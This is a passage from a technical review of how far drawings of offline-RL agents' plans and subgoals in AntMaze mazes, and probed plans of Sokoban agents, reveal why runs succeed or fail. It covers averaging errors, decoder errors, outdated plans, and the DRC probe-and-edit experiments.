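If the loss uses plain distance, the prediction follows the more popular route unless the split is exactly even. Whether averaging is a plausible explanation for the Planning Transformer therefore depends partly on whether its loss uses plain or squared distance, which its paper doesn't specify. The waypoint network in *Waypoint Transformer* is a clearer candidate because it uses mean squared error. *Waypoint Transformer* also lists as a limitation that this family of methods cannot learn from data with several distinct outcomes.

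The recordings must also contain such a split among runs with the same start and goal. If the planner that guided the recorded ants always chose the same route between two places, the routes being averaged would differ little.

#### Predicting one token at a time

The Planning Transformer predicts its tokens one at a time, apparently without random sampling, which limits averaging but doesn't remove it.

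Suppose the two routes share a corridor as far as (2, 0), where one token falls, and the next token falls at (4, 2) or (4, −2). The network's input is the same for both routes when it predicts this next token, so squared error still leads it to predict the average of the two positions, (4, 0). That point is inside a wall, where no ant ever went. The network now has to continue from there, but in training it learned to continue only from real positions, such as from (4, 2) to (6, 2) or from (4, −2) to (6, −2). It may return to one of the routes, leaving a single bad keypoint, or continue through the middle. A network that predicted all ten positions at once from the start and goal would do worse, because every keypoint beyond the fork would be an average.

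Closely spaced tokens can lead the plan onto one route. If the first token after the fork falls where the routes are only 20 centimetres apart, their average is still in free space. A small upward error makes the input slightly more like the upper route, so the next token may be further up, and soon the plan follows that route. With logarithmic spacing, this could happen at a fork close to the ant, where tokens are close together. At a distant fork, the first token after the shared corridor falls where the routes are already far apart, so their average is more likely to be inside a wall.

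Two sets of experiments fit this account. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, trained networks to predict a complete 60-step path around obstacles from a single image. A network that gave one fixed answer predicted the invalid average path in all four tasks and never succeeded. Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, tested a squared-error network that chose its actions step by step in a driving simulator. Half the recorded drives went left around a building and half went right. The network turned right in 98% of its runs, never turned left, and reached the goal 98% of the time. This is probably because any small lean to the right made the next camera image resemble the right-hand recordings. The Planning Transformer's plans fall between these cases because each token affects the next, but the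 network gets no new observation until it replans.

#### What sampling would change

Random sampling only helps if the network predicts a distribution, and a network trained with squared error outputs a single position. Bishop solved this with a network that outputs several possible centres, each with a width and a probability. Shafiullah and colleagues grouped the recorded actions into bins. Their network predicts a probability for each bin, samples one, and then adds a small correction to get a precise action. In the driving task, it went left in 34% of runs and right in 64%.

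A planner could treat positions in the same way. With one bin around (4, 2) and another around (4, −2), it would choose one of them, and the next token would continue from a place that ants visited. The choice wouldn't have to be random, since always taking the most probable bin also avoids the average. The bins have to be small enough to separate the two positions, because a bin that contains both could bring the average back.

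Other samplers use a continuous function to turn random numbers directly into paths. Some numbers give the upper route and others the lower one, and numbers in between may give paths into the wall. Datres and colleagues tested in-between inputs for one such sampler. In their two tasks with 16 possible routes, 46% and 55% of these inputs gave invalid paths, and the sampler succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs. In the two tasks with fewer routes, a negligible share of in-between inputs gave invalid paths, and the sampler succeeded almost every time. Sampling therefore makes wall crossings rarer but doesn't rule them out, and diffusion planners do produce some.

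#### Testing for an average

An obvious test for a planner that samples is to draw several plans from the same state. If some go above the wall and some below, a version of the planner that gave one fixed answer might average them into a path through the wall. The test would be useless for the Planning Transformer as published, because the same input should give the same plan.

Even when several plans are sampled, their agreement is weak evidence that only one route is good. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled many actions from a robot policy when pushing a block from the left or the right was equally good, and every sample went to the same side. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) likewise finds that trained policies often keep only one of the options demonstrated for a given observation.

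The neglected option may also be present but rare. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), a standard diffusion policy took the less common side in only 2.4% of runs on a block-pushing task, and a change to its training raised this to 35%. At 2.4%, twenty samples would have about a 38% chance of including the rarer side at least once, and a 95% chance would require about 124 samples.

A more direct test is to collect the recorded runs with a similar start and goal, check whether they split around the wall, and calculate their mean position at the same point in the plan. Averaging is a good explanation if 70% of the runs pass above the wall and the suspicious keypoint is near (4, 0.8), but not if all of them pass above.

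Another test is to move the start in small steps so that the share of ants passing above the wall rises from 0 to 100%. The keypoint should slide gradually through the wall if the network averages the two routes, but jump from one side to the other if the network commits to one.

Two results suggest averaging may be less common than the simple example implies. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct options the recordings contain at a typical moment in five standard robot benchmarks, and every estimate was between 1.0 and 1.25. Pan and colleagues found that networks trained to predict a single action did about as well as samplers on most of 28 benchmarks. But the recordings could still split evenly between options at a few moments, and one such fork in a maze is enough to put a keypoint in a wall.

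### Errors in a decoder

Some agents plan with hidden codes, which are lists of numbers learned by the network. Before anyone can draw such a plan, a decoder has to turn each code into x and y coordinates. If the decoder is wrong, a good plan can appear to cross a wall. The Planning Transformer's AntMaze tokens are already coordinates, so decoder error can't explain any wall crossings in its drawings.

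A drawn plan could cross a wall in the camera-based version of AntMaze that Lee and colleagues tested, where each image becomes a code of 16 numbers. If two corridors look alike to the camera and have similar codes, a decoder trained with squared error might place such a code halfway between them, possibly inside a wall. The ant could still walk correctly, because its controller works from the code and never receives the drawn position.

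Researchers can check the decoder by encoding recorded moments whose true positions are known, decoding them, and measuring the error. The test involves no planning, so any error must come from the encoding or decoding. If the typical error is 80 centimetres, a keypoint 50 centimetres inside a wall is no evidence of a bad plan.

### An old plan in a new place

A drawn plan can end up inside a wall if its points are relative to the ant and the illustrator adds them to the wrong ant position. Suppose the ant is at (1, 0) in an L-shaped corridor whose outer wall begins at x = 4.5, and it makes a plan with relative points (2.5, 0.5) and (3, 3). On the map these points are at (3.5, 0.5) and (4, 3), both in free space. Ten steps later the ant is at (1.6, 0.1). If the illustrator adds the old plan to this new position, the points are drawn at (4.1, 0.6) and (4.6, 3.1), and the second is inside the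 wall.

An old plan can also mislead even when its keypoints are in the right place. Suppose an ant plans a route through the left-hand corridor, but stumbles into the right-hand one and gets stuck. If the old plan is drawn with the ant's current position, the two are on opposite sides of a wall. A line from the ant to the next keypoint will then cross the wall, although the network never predicted that crossing.

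With a replanning interval of 10 steps, the plan the ant is following is at most 10 steps old. A plan from the start of the run, drawn to explain a failure at step 300, is about 30 plans out of date. Saving the time step and the ant's position with every plan makes it possible to draw the one the ant was following when it stopped. If the crossing disappears in that drawing, it came from drawing an outdated plan. If the crossing remains, and the plan dates from before the ant stopped, a planning error becomes more likely.

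### What the drawing leaves out

A run can fail even when the drawn plan stays clear of every wall. In Lee and colleagues' tests, ants sometimes failed to follow stretches of real recorded paths, even though those paths were walkable. One reason is that walking involves much more than two coordinates.

A plan drawing shows only two of the 29 numbers in the ant's state. The other 27 are 13 for the ant's posture and 14 for its velocities, by the count on TensorFlow's *d4rl_antmaze* page.

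These omissions matter most at corners. Two ants can have the same plan around a corner, but the one walking slowly and upright gets around it, while the one moving fast and tipping over hits the wall or falls. Spacing the keypoints by distance also removes timing information, so the same plan fits an ant that takes 20 steps to reach the next keypoint and one that takes 200.

To control the joints, the action head chooses eight torques at each of the ten steps between one plan and the next. That makes 80 numbers, while the whole plan contains 20. Any of those torques can be wrong without changing the plan. A graph of the torso's height and tilt over the same time steps would show a fall, which the map can't.

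The drawing also reduces the ant to a point. A line 20 centimetres from a wall looks clear, but it is too close for a robot whose legs reach further. Robot planners allow for this by treating obstacles as larger than they are. In *Multimodal MPC via Bayesian Set Optimization for Dynamic Manipulation* (2026), the planner for a rope-swinging robot adds a 2-centimetre margin around a cylinder 10 centimetres wide. Thickening the walls on an AntMaze map by the reach of the ant's legs would show which plans pass too close.

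When a robot moves in three dimensions, a drawing that leaves out height can also show a false crossing. In one of the rope experiments, the path of the rope's tip appears to overlap the cylinder in a flat projection, but the tip passes over the top.

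## Subgoal drawings from other maze agents

An ant can still reach its goal when its plan crosses a wall because of sparse keypoints, averaging or a faulty decoder, so some runs with such plans should succeed. Choi, Lee and Seo describe what looks like one of these runs in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. Their agent, CoGHP, predicts a short chain of subgoals and then an action. They drew the chain at successive moments on the way to a goal, and they also disturbed the subgoals and measured how often the ant still arrived.

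### A subgoal in the wall

CoGHP starts from the ant's state $s$ and the goal $g$. It predicts the farthest subgoal first, then the nearer ones, and finally the action:

$$(s, g) \rightarrow z_H \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow a$$

Here $H$ is the number of subgoals, $z_1$ is the one nearest the ant, and each prediction has all the earlier ones in its input. Choi, Lee and Seo predict the farthest subgoal first and work inwards, so that the prediction of the nearest one can depend on the whole chain. The Planning Transformer works outwards from the ant. In the giant ant maze, working inwards scored 78% with two subgoals and 61% with five, against 71% and 50% for working outwards. In the large maze the order made no difference.

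A single network, an MLP-Mixer, makes all these predictions. It combines the items of a sequence using weights fixed in training, whereas a transformer computes new attention weights for every input. Fixed weights suit CoGHP because each position in its sequence always has the same role. A version with a transformer of about the same size scored 66% in the giant maze.

CoGHP's training targets are states at regular intervals along a recorded run, 50 steps apart in the giant maze. Training gives more weight to recorded subgoals that brought the ant closer to the goal, according to a learned estimate, and to recorded actions that brought it closer to the nearest subgoal. This weighting favours good routes, while the Planning Transformer imitates whatever the recorded ants did.

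Each subgoal is a hidden code, a list of 128 numbers in the giant maze, and none of those numbers is the ant's x or y position. To draw the codes, Choi, Lee and Seo trained a decoder alongside the policy. The decoder turns each code back into a state, and training reduces the difference between that state and the recorded one. They plot only the state's x and y coordinates. The agent doesn't use the decoded positions to act, so a misplaced dot could be the decoder's error.

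A picture in the main text shows an ant that starts at the bottom right of the giant maze and has to reach the top left. Its three subgoals are all "on or near the optimal path". The appendix follows the same task for longer and reports that the farthest subgoal sometimes falls in an unreachable place, such as a wall, while the nearest one stays reachable. By the end of the description the ant is approaching its goal, so the unreachable subgoals apparently didn't stop it.

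This makes sense because CoGHP's network makes new subgoals at every time step, and the ant only needs a sensible next target. If the drawn agent used the usual spacing, its farthest subgoal was 150 steps ahead, and the network would replace it about 150 times before the ant could get there. The nearest subgoal had the faulty one in its input but was still in free space, so the mistake didn't spread down the chain.

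A rule that predicts failure whenever a plan crosses a wall would therefore raise many false alarms. A 1,000-step run contains 1,000 chains. If 1% of them had a subgoal in a wall, the average run would contain ten such chains, and the rule would flag nearly every run unless those chains were concentrated in a few runs. A more useful rule would be based on the nearest subgoal, or on a crossing that persists while the ant makes no progress.

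Choi, Lee and Seo use "sometimes" and "consistently" to describe drawings from one task, but they give no counts and don't compare successful runs with failed ones. The drawings also come from an agent with three subgoals, not the two-subgoal agent that scored 78%.

In some other agents, a subgoal in a wall would be a much more serious sign than in CoGHP. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) describes an ant whose run ends if it misses its current subgoal. A subgoal that really lies in a wall therefore guarantees failure, whereas CoGHP gives its ant another subgoal one step later. The paper shows the ant's first subgoals and the resulting paths after 10,000, 150,000 and 500,000 training steps. Over that time, the agent drops unreachable areas from its list of candidates.

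### Adding noise to the subgoals

Choi, Lee and Seo tested how much CoGHP depends on accurate subgoals by adding random noise to them while the agent was running. They did the same to HIQL, in which a high-level network chooses a subgoal and a separate low-level network chooses actions to reach it. They also trained two altered versions of CoGHP, one with a separate network for choosing actions and one that learned from its own predicted subgoals instead of the recorded ones. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, with the standard deviation across eight trained copies.

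| Agent | Giant ant maze | Moving two cubes |
|---|---|---|
| CoGHP | 78 ± 8 | 54 ± 5 |
| CoGHP with noise | 73 ± 2 | 53 ± 5 |
| CoGHP with a separate action network | 56 ± 6 | 3 ± 2 |
| CoGHP trained on its own subgoals | 18 ± 5 | 3 ± 2 |
| HIQL | 65 ± 5 | 2 ± 1 |
| HIQL with noise | 33 ± 6 | 1 ± 1 |

In the maze, HIQL succeeded about half as often with noise as without it. CoGHP dropped five points, a small enough change that it could be due to chance. The cube task is little help in judging how noise affects HIQL, because HIQL almost never succeeded there even without noise.

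Choi, Lee and Seo suggest that CoGHP copes better because it chooses each action based on the whole sequence, including the final goal. HIQL's low-level network receives the subgoal but not the final goal, so when the subgoal is wrong, nothing else indicates where to go. If they are right, a drawing of CoGHP's subgoals shows less about what the ant will do than a drawing of HIQL's, because CoGHP can partly ignore a bad subgoal.

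But the noise may have been too small to change the route. If it moves a subgoal by 30 centimetres in a wide corridor, an ant that follows its subgoals closely will still take the right corridor, so its success doesn't show that it can do without them. Choi, Lee and Seo don't give the size of the noise. HIQL's large drop shows that the noise was big enough to affect it, but the two agents learn their codes separately, so the same change to the numbers could move one agent's subgoal by metres and the other's by centimetres. Since CoGHP already has a decoder, it would be easy to decode the noisy subgoals and measure how far they moved on the map.

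Random noise is also easier to tolerate than a consistent mistake. If the noise is new at every step, errors to the left and right largely cancel, and the average of 50 independent shifts is about a seventh the size of a single shift. But a network that has wrongly learned that a passage exists will make the same mistake in plan after plan, so CoGHP's 73% is a poor guide to how often CoGHP would succeed with such plans.

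The version with a separate action network shows more clearly that a good chain of subgoals isn't enough. It generates subgoals with the same model, so its drawings should look much like the original's, yet its success rate in the mazes was 22 percentage points lower and it almost never moved the cubes successfully. But nobody seems to have drawn its subgoals, and training the parts separately could have made those subgoals worse. Choi, Lee and Seo also don't report adding noise to this version. If noise lowered its score as sharply as it lowered HIQL's, that would be good evidence that CoGHP is robust because it uses a single network.

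CoGHP may still use its subgoals, since a version without any did poorly in both the large and giant mazes. As with the Planning Transformer, some of that benefit could come from learning to predict subgoals rather than from following them. SAW, another agent in the same comparison, learns with the help of subgoals but acts without them, and it scored 73% in the giant maze.

### More subgoals make a fuller drawing

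Adding subgoals gives a more detailed drawing, with less room for a line to cut a corner. It doesn't necessarily give a better agent. These are CoGHP's success rates in the giant ant maze, in percent:

| Number of subgoals | 10 steps apart | 50 steps apart | 100 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 66 | 44 |
| 2 | 32 | 78 | 44 |
| 5 | 33 | 61 | 53 |

Five subgoals placed 10 steps apart cover the same stretch of route as one subgoal 50 steps away. The five would make a more informative drawing, but the agent using them succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 66% for the agent using one. The gap was wider in the large maze, at 41% compared with 90%. Spacing mattered more than number there too. With subgoals 50 steps apart, the score stayed between 90% and 92% for one, two or five subgoals, but fell with ten.

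*Navigation with QPHIL* gives a likely reason why close spacing hurts in its discussion of HIQL. To pick a subgoal, the agent must estimate how much closer each candidate would bring the ant to the goal. When the goal is far away and the candidates are only a few steps from the ant, they all look about equally good, so errors in the estimates determine which one the agent picks.

Extra subgoals reduced CoGHP's success more when it controlled a robot arm. In a task that involves opening, unlocking and placing objects, it succeeded 78% of the time with one subgoal and 8% with two, both at a spacing of 10 steps. Choi, Lee and Seo think that a detailed chain of subgoals restricts the arm too much when it needs precise movements.

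Performance also depended heavily on the weight that training gave to subgoal errors. In the giant maze, with the weight on action errors fixed at 1, CoGHP scored 79% when the weight on subgoal errors was 0.02 and 2% when it was 1. Choi, Lee and Seo attribute the collapse to unstable training. They don't report how accurate the subgoals were at each weight, but a developer who raised the subgoal weight to get better drawings could easily end up with an ant that rarely reaches the goal.

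### Different readings of the same pattern

The way a subgoal is drawn can determine whether it can appear in a wall. *HIQL* (2023) uses two methods. For the large AntMaze, it trains a version whose subgoals are ordinary states and plots their x and y coordinates directly, so a bad subgoal could appear anywhere. For a maze from the Procgen collection of video games, where the subgoals are codes of ten numbers, it puts the dot at the maze position whose code is closest to the subgoal's. If the search covers only positions the agent can occupy, this second method will never draw a subgoal in a wall, however poor the code.

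*HIQL* concludes from these drawings that its subgoals are appropriate and lead to the goal. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reports that in the giant maze, HIQL often fails to produce valid subgoals and then fails the task. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the giant maze is harder, so good drawings from one maze are weak evidence of how well the same method works in a larger one.

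The paper also draws the subgoals of its own planner, DSP, and finds that successive subgoals often land in the same small area. It argues that these subgoals are still valid and that the planner is repeating its instruction because the ant has stumbled, so it doesn't count this as a planning failure. Yet when HIQL's subgoals stay in one area during successful runs, the paper takes this as a sign that the agent is stuck in a local optimum, a place that looks better than everything nearby.

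Both readings could be correct, but a map of dots can't establish that, and a record of the ant's body would help. If the ant had tipped over or been pushed off course before each repeated subgoal, and then moved on, DSP's subgoals were probably corrections. If it was walking normally but making no progress, the planner more likely caused the repetition.

CoGHP's subgoals bunch up too, when the ant gets close to its goal. Choi, Lee and Seo take this as evidence that the network adapts the chain to the task rather than spacing the subgoals regularly. A simpler explanation is that the network learns to put its subgoals in the same place because, when fewer than 50 steps of a recorded run remain, all the training targets are the run's last state.

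### Plans made of regions

Planning in areas is one way to avoid misleading lines and points. QPHIL, the agent in *Navigation with QPHIL*, divides the maze into numbered regions, 32 in the large AntMaze and 48 in the ultra. Its plan is a list of regions, such as 3, 7, 8, 15. One network generates the list, and another walks the ant to each region in turn. After the last region, a third network takes the ant to the exact goal.

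QPHIL learns the regions from recordings. Part of its training encourages it to assign moments close together in time to the same region and moments far apart to different ones. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are a long walk apart, so they should end up in different regions. In the published maps, the region borders tend to follow the walls.

Such a plan is impossible if it contains two consecutive regions with no passage between them. A program could look for these pairs by checking whether any recorded ant went directly from one region to the other, so nobody would have to judge whether a line touches a wall. The check still depends on well-chosen regions. If region 7 covered both sides of a wall, an ant could satisfy "go to region 7" on the wrong side, and the drawing would still look fine.

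QPHIL normally makes one plan at the start and keeps it for the whole run, so a drawing of that plan doesn't go out of date, unlike a drawing of the Planning Transformer's first plan. The QPHIL paper also reports a test in an "extreme" maze, with replanning whenever the ant entered a region that wasn't next on the list. Choosing the shortest of ten new plans changed the success rate from 50.0% to 44.3% on one dataset and from 39.5% to 50.3% on the other. The results varied by about 7 to 16 points between trained copies, so neither difference is clear. The ants may rarely have strayed, or may often have found their way back to the old plan.

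Planning in regions doesn't seem to reduce performance much. In the ultra maze, QPHIL reached the goal in 61.8% or 70.3% of runs on the diverse dataset, depending on how it was trained, compared with 34.9% for the Planning Transformer. In the large maze, the two performed about equally. However, the drawing is coarser, showing which regions the ant should pass through but not how it should take a corner inside one.

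### Subgoals as pictures

When a simulated ant navigates by camera, its subgoals may have no coordinates to plot. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) decoded such subgoals into images. Their agent, Director, has a "manager" network that sets a new goal every eight steps and a "worker" network that moves the ant's joints. Each goal is a list of 1,024 numbers, which a decoder turns into a picture of what the ant should see when it reaches the goal.

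In one ant maze, each wall has its own colour and serves as a landmark in the pictures. The first pictures show a purple wall in the middle of the maze. Later ones show the object that the ant has to touch, and then the brown wall behind it. Heading for that wall makes the ant step onto the object, though the same target drawn on a map might have looked like a mistake.

Director's goals probably affect what it does, because the standard version rewards the worker only for matching the manager's goal, not for completing the task. Hafner and colleagues also trained workers with both rewards, and these did better on standard benchmarks. But this training can favour departing from the manager's goal whenever another action earns more total reward, so the pictures may be a less reliable guide to these workers' behaviour.

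A picture can also omit part of a goal. When Director controls a walking figure, the decoded goals show a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the manager's goal probably also includes high speed, which a still image can't show. They suggest that people could use decoded goals to investigate failures afterwards and, in some situations, to intervene while the agent is running, but they didn't test either use.

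Choi, Lee and Seo trained a decoder to turn CoGHP's subgoals into images in a camera-based ant maze with coloured floor tiles. The floor colours and wall layout in each image indicate roughly where the subgoal is, but someone would have to work out its position from the picture before checking it against a map.

### A plan with no place on the map

Some plans can't be drawn on a map because they don't consist of places. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single list of numbers as the plan for a whole run. Before the agent moves, it starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them until a return predictor gives the return that the operator asked for. The list then stays fixed, and the network uses it to choose each action.

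The paper's maze pictures show paths that the agent walked and paths from the training data, not plans. Kong and colleagues plot the plans using t-SNE, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while trying to keep similar lists close together. A point on the left of a t-SNE plot doesn't represent the left side of the maze, and the distance between two separate groups of points is often meaningless.

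In Kong and colleagues' plot, the random starting numbers behind the test plans lie apart from those behind the training runs. After the network transforms them into plans, some mix with the training plans and the rest lie in between. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agent "understands" that its test plans are unlikely in the training data. The plot supports only the narrower claim that asking for a high return leads to unusual starting numbers. It can't show which corridor the agent will take.

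*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) extends this kind of plot by showing paths that an ant walked both in the maze and in the space of subgoal codes, using t-SNE and two other methods at three stages of training. The paper argues that the codes come to reflect which places are connected. The side-by-side views make this easier to check, and using three methods reduces the risk that the pattern comes from one of them. The plots still describe the codes in general and don't explain a particular failed run.

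Someone could map a plan from the Latent Plan Transformer by holding it fixed, running the agent from several starting points and plotting the paths. If the paths all went through the same corridor, and a different plan sent the agent elsewhere, that would show what the plan does. But this would take many runs and rely on observing the agent's behavior.

### Where the runs ended

It may be better to start by watching the agent, even when its plan can be drawn. In *Waypoint Transformer*, Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues marked where the ant ended up in each of 100 runs in the large AntMaze. They made one map for their agent and another for a version without waypoints. Both maps can be made without a plan, a decoder or access to the network.

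Far fewer ants finished near the beginning of the maze with waypoints than without them, and the remaining failures were more common around the final turn than elsewhere. The authors suggest that ants get stuck at a few difficult points, and that fixing this could bring the success rate close to 100%. More than a quarter of the agent's runs still fail, and the cluster at the final turn is a useful place to look for the cause.

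The map shows where the agent failed but not why. Drawing the waypoints from every run that reached the final turn, including the successful ones, could help find the cause.

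## Sokoban experiments on predicting and changing an agent's plan

Researchers have used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid, to measure how much a plan helps an observer predict the agent's next moves and whether the agent would behave differently with a different plan. Maps of waypoints and final positions do not measure either.

The player can push a box but not pull it, and can't push two boxes at once. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playing area. At each step the player moves up, down, left or right, or stays put.

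Sokoban suits these tests better than AntMaze. The layout changes from level to level, so an observer can't guess the route from the agent's usual path, as they could in AntMaze. Each move is one of five options, so a prediction is either right or wrong. A plan goes from one square to the next, so a drawing of it has no long gaps to fill with straight lines. Researchers can also build a level with exactly two routes and see which one the agent takes.

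None of the agents in these experiments is a Planning Transformer. They learned by trial and error in the game, not from recordings, and they see the whole board, including the walls. Some search through possible futures before each move. Others keep any plan they have in the network's internal signals, not as a list of positions in its input. Their success rates therefore don't indicate how well a Planning Transformer would score, but the same test designs can be applied to one, and the results can be misread in several of the same ways.

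### Predicting the next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban and measured how well another network could predict their moves:

- MuZero has a learned model of the game. Before each move, it tries out sequences of moves in the model, then makes the move that its search visited most often.
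- Thinker also has a learned model, but it learns for itself how to use it.
- DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has no separate model and no built-in search. It still behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move.
- IMPALA has neither a model nor a search, and agents like it usually do badly at tasks that need planning.

Chung and colleagues trained the predicting network on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested it on another 10,000. The network had to predict the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. A baseline version received only the board and the move the agent was about to make. For MuZero, a second version also received the agent's plan, which was the sequence of moves and predicted boards that the agent's search had visited most. With 50,000 training moves, the baseline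 was right 40% of the time, and the version with the plan was right 87% of the time.

By this measure, the forecast value of MuZero's plan is 47 percentage points, but this gain depends on the scoring. If errors on the five moves were independent, predicting all five correctly 40% and 87% of the time would correspond to getting about 83% and 97% of single moves right, a gap of only 14 points. Any forecast value therefore needs a stated horizon and scoring rule. MuZero also searches again before every move, so it may depart from the plan.

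Access to Thinker's plans helped about as much. For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues gave the predictor some of the network's internal signals instead, and accuracy rose only moderately. The signals might contain a plan, or they might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. IMPALA shows no sign of planning, but its signals still improved prediction, which suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the effect. Better prediction from an agent's internal signals is therefore not enough to show that the agent has a plan.

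For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues trained a model of the game alongside each agent, ran the agent in the model for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. The predictions were more accurate than those made from MuZero's or Thinker's plans, because the model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent did almost exactly what the real one would do.

This is a problem for plan drawings in AntMaze, which is itself a simulation. To find out whether the ant is about to get stuck, one can copy its complete state, run the agent forward and watch. If there were random noise in the joint torques, this would take several runs, but they would probably still give a better forecast than the plan. Forecasting from a plan is more useful for a physical robot, whose surroundings are hard to simulate accurately.

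### Predictions from a faulty model

Chung and colleagues also made the game harder to model in three ways. In one version, they shrank the model to a quarter of its usual width so that it made more mistakes. In another, a random quarter of the agent's moves had no effect. In the last, the board showed the player up to one square away from its true position.

Action predictions generally lost less accuracy with MuZero's and Thinker's plans than with simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that a search can still find good moves when details of the predicted board are wrong, as long as its reward estimates are good. A simulated agent has to react to those wrong boards, which may be unlike any it saw in training. The team trained only one agent of each kind for each of these versions, so this comparison is less certain than the main result.

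In one example from the shrunken model, the player pushes a box through a wall. A plan made with that model could contain the same impossible move and still help predict the agent's next few real moves, particularly if the impossible one comes late in the plan.

The results for predicting events differed from those for predicting actions. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a predictor raises few false alarms and misses few real events. Plans from MuZero and Thinker improved these predictions. The internal signals of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward, so training did not encourage the networks to track it. The models in MuZero and Thinker were also trained to reproduce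 the whole board, including the blue square. When the models were poor, neither plans nor simulations had a consistent advantage in predicting events.

An AntMaze plan might predict the ant's next turn well but be poor at predicting when the ant's posture will leave it stuck at a wall.

### Reading DRC's plan square by square

DRC has no list of future positions to plot, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for a plan in DRC's memory, which is laid out like the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times per move.

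They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to answer two questions about each square. From which direction will the agent next step onto it? In which direction will the agent next push a box off it? Each question has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". For each answer $k$, the probe multiplies the square's 32 numbers $g$ by 32 learned weights $w_k$ and adds up the results:

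$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe picks the answer with the highest total. A probe this small has little capacity to compute a route itself, so if its answers are accurate, the information is probably already in the memory.

For the agent's own movements, probes on the third layer had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.84 for the four directions. For boxes, probes on the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93. Baseline probes that received the contents of the same square on the board scored no higher than 0.23 for the agent and 0.31 for boxes, but one square contains almost no information about a route. With a three-by-three patch, the baselines' scores rose to about 0.34 and 0.41, while those of the probes on the memory rose to 0.87 and 0.93. This larger baseline was still only a weighted sum over nine squares, whereas Chung and colleagues' baseline was a deep network that received the whole board. The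 gap between Bush and colleagues' probes and baselines therefore probably overstates how much a well-informed observer would gain from the plan.

To draw the plan, Bush and colleagues put an arrow on every square where a probe gives a direction. The arrows tend to join into paths from boxes to targets. These paths often contain mistakes, such as one missing arrow in an otherwise complete route, and the agent's path has more mistakes than the boxes' paths. The mistakes are almost always gone a few moves later.

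The timing of the drawing matters here too. In one level, the first drawing shows a box going down a short corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box. A few updates later, the plan takes the box along a longer route that works. Someone who saw only the first drawing could easily report a planning failure that never happened. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its plans became steadily more accurate.

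Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. In all five examples where a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed its plan in three of five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two. When they removed the player from the board, the network still planned routes for the boxes, though in some levels the plan later disappeared.

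#### A map without a timetable

DRC doesn't appear to store its plan as a simple list of future moves, such as "left, left, up, right", at least not in a form that a linear probe can find. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained larger probes on a layer's entire memory to predict each of the agent's next ten moves. These did only a little better than probes that received the board.

DRC's plan shows what will happen at each square but not when. If two planned paths lead away from the agent, the arrows don't show which the agent will take first. A Planning Transformer's plan is an ordered series of keypoints, so it is easier to read as a route. It is also easier to replace, since each keypoint has its own place in the input.

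### Changing DRC's route

Probes show that DRC's memory predicts its moves, but the network might not use that information to choose them. Bush and colleagues tested this by editing the memory. To make a square look more like answer $k$, they added the probe's own weights to the square's numbers:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The probe's total for that answer then rises by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive. The experiments test whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

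The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, for either the agent or a box. Without any edit, the agent takes the short route. They marked squares along the short route as "never" at every step, and put an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had used it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random numbers of similar overall size. The table gives the percentage of successes over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five sets of probes.

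| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In the third layer, the edits controlled both routes well. The random edits sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels, with standard deviations above 30 points, so some sets of random numbers must have worked often and others hardly ever. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore an improvement of only about 25 points over random edits, which makes it weaker evidence than it would seem without this control.

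Rerouting the agent seems to depend mostly on closing the short route. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks and kept only the arrows, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Stronger edits raised the success rate up to a point, but beyond that they pushed the memory so far from its usual values that the rate declined.

Another set of levels gives some evidence about why an agent fails. Each has a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a reward immediately but seals the corridor. DRC failed all 200 of these levels when it had no extra time. In similar levels with long corridors, its drawn plan had an arrow leading the agent into the box before the agent made this mistake.

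Bush and colleagues then corrected the plan, for example by adding an arrow that takes the agent into the corridor. When they edited the right layer at the right strength, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. This is much better evidence than a drawing of a failed run, because the failure went away when they changed the plan but not the level.

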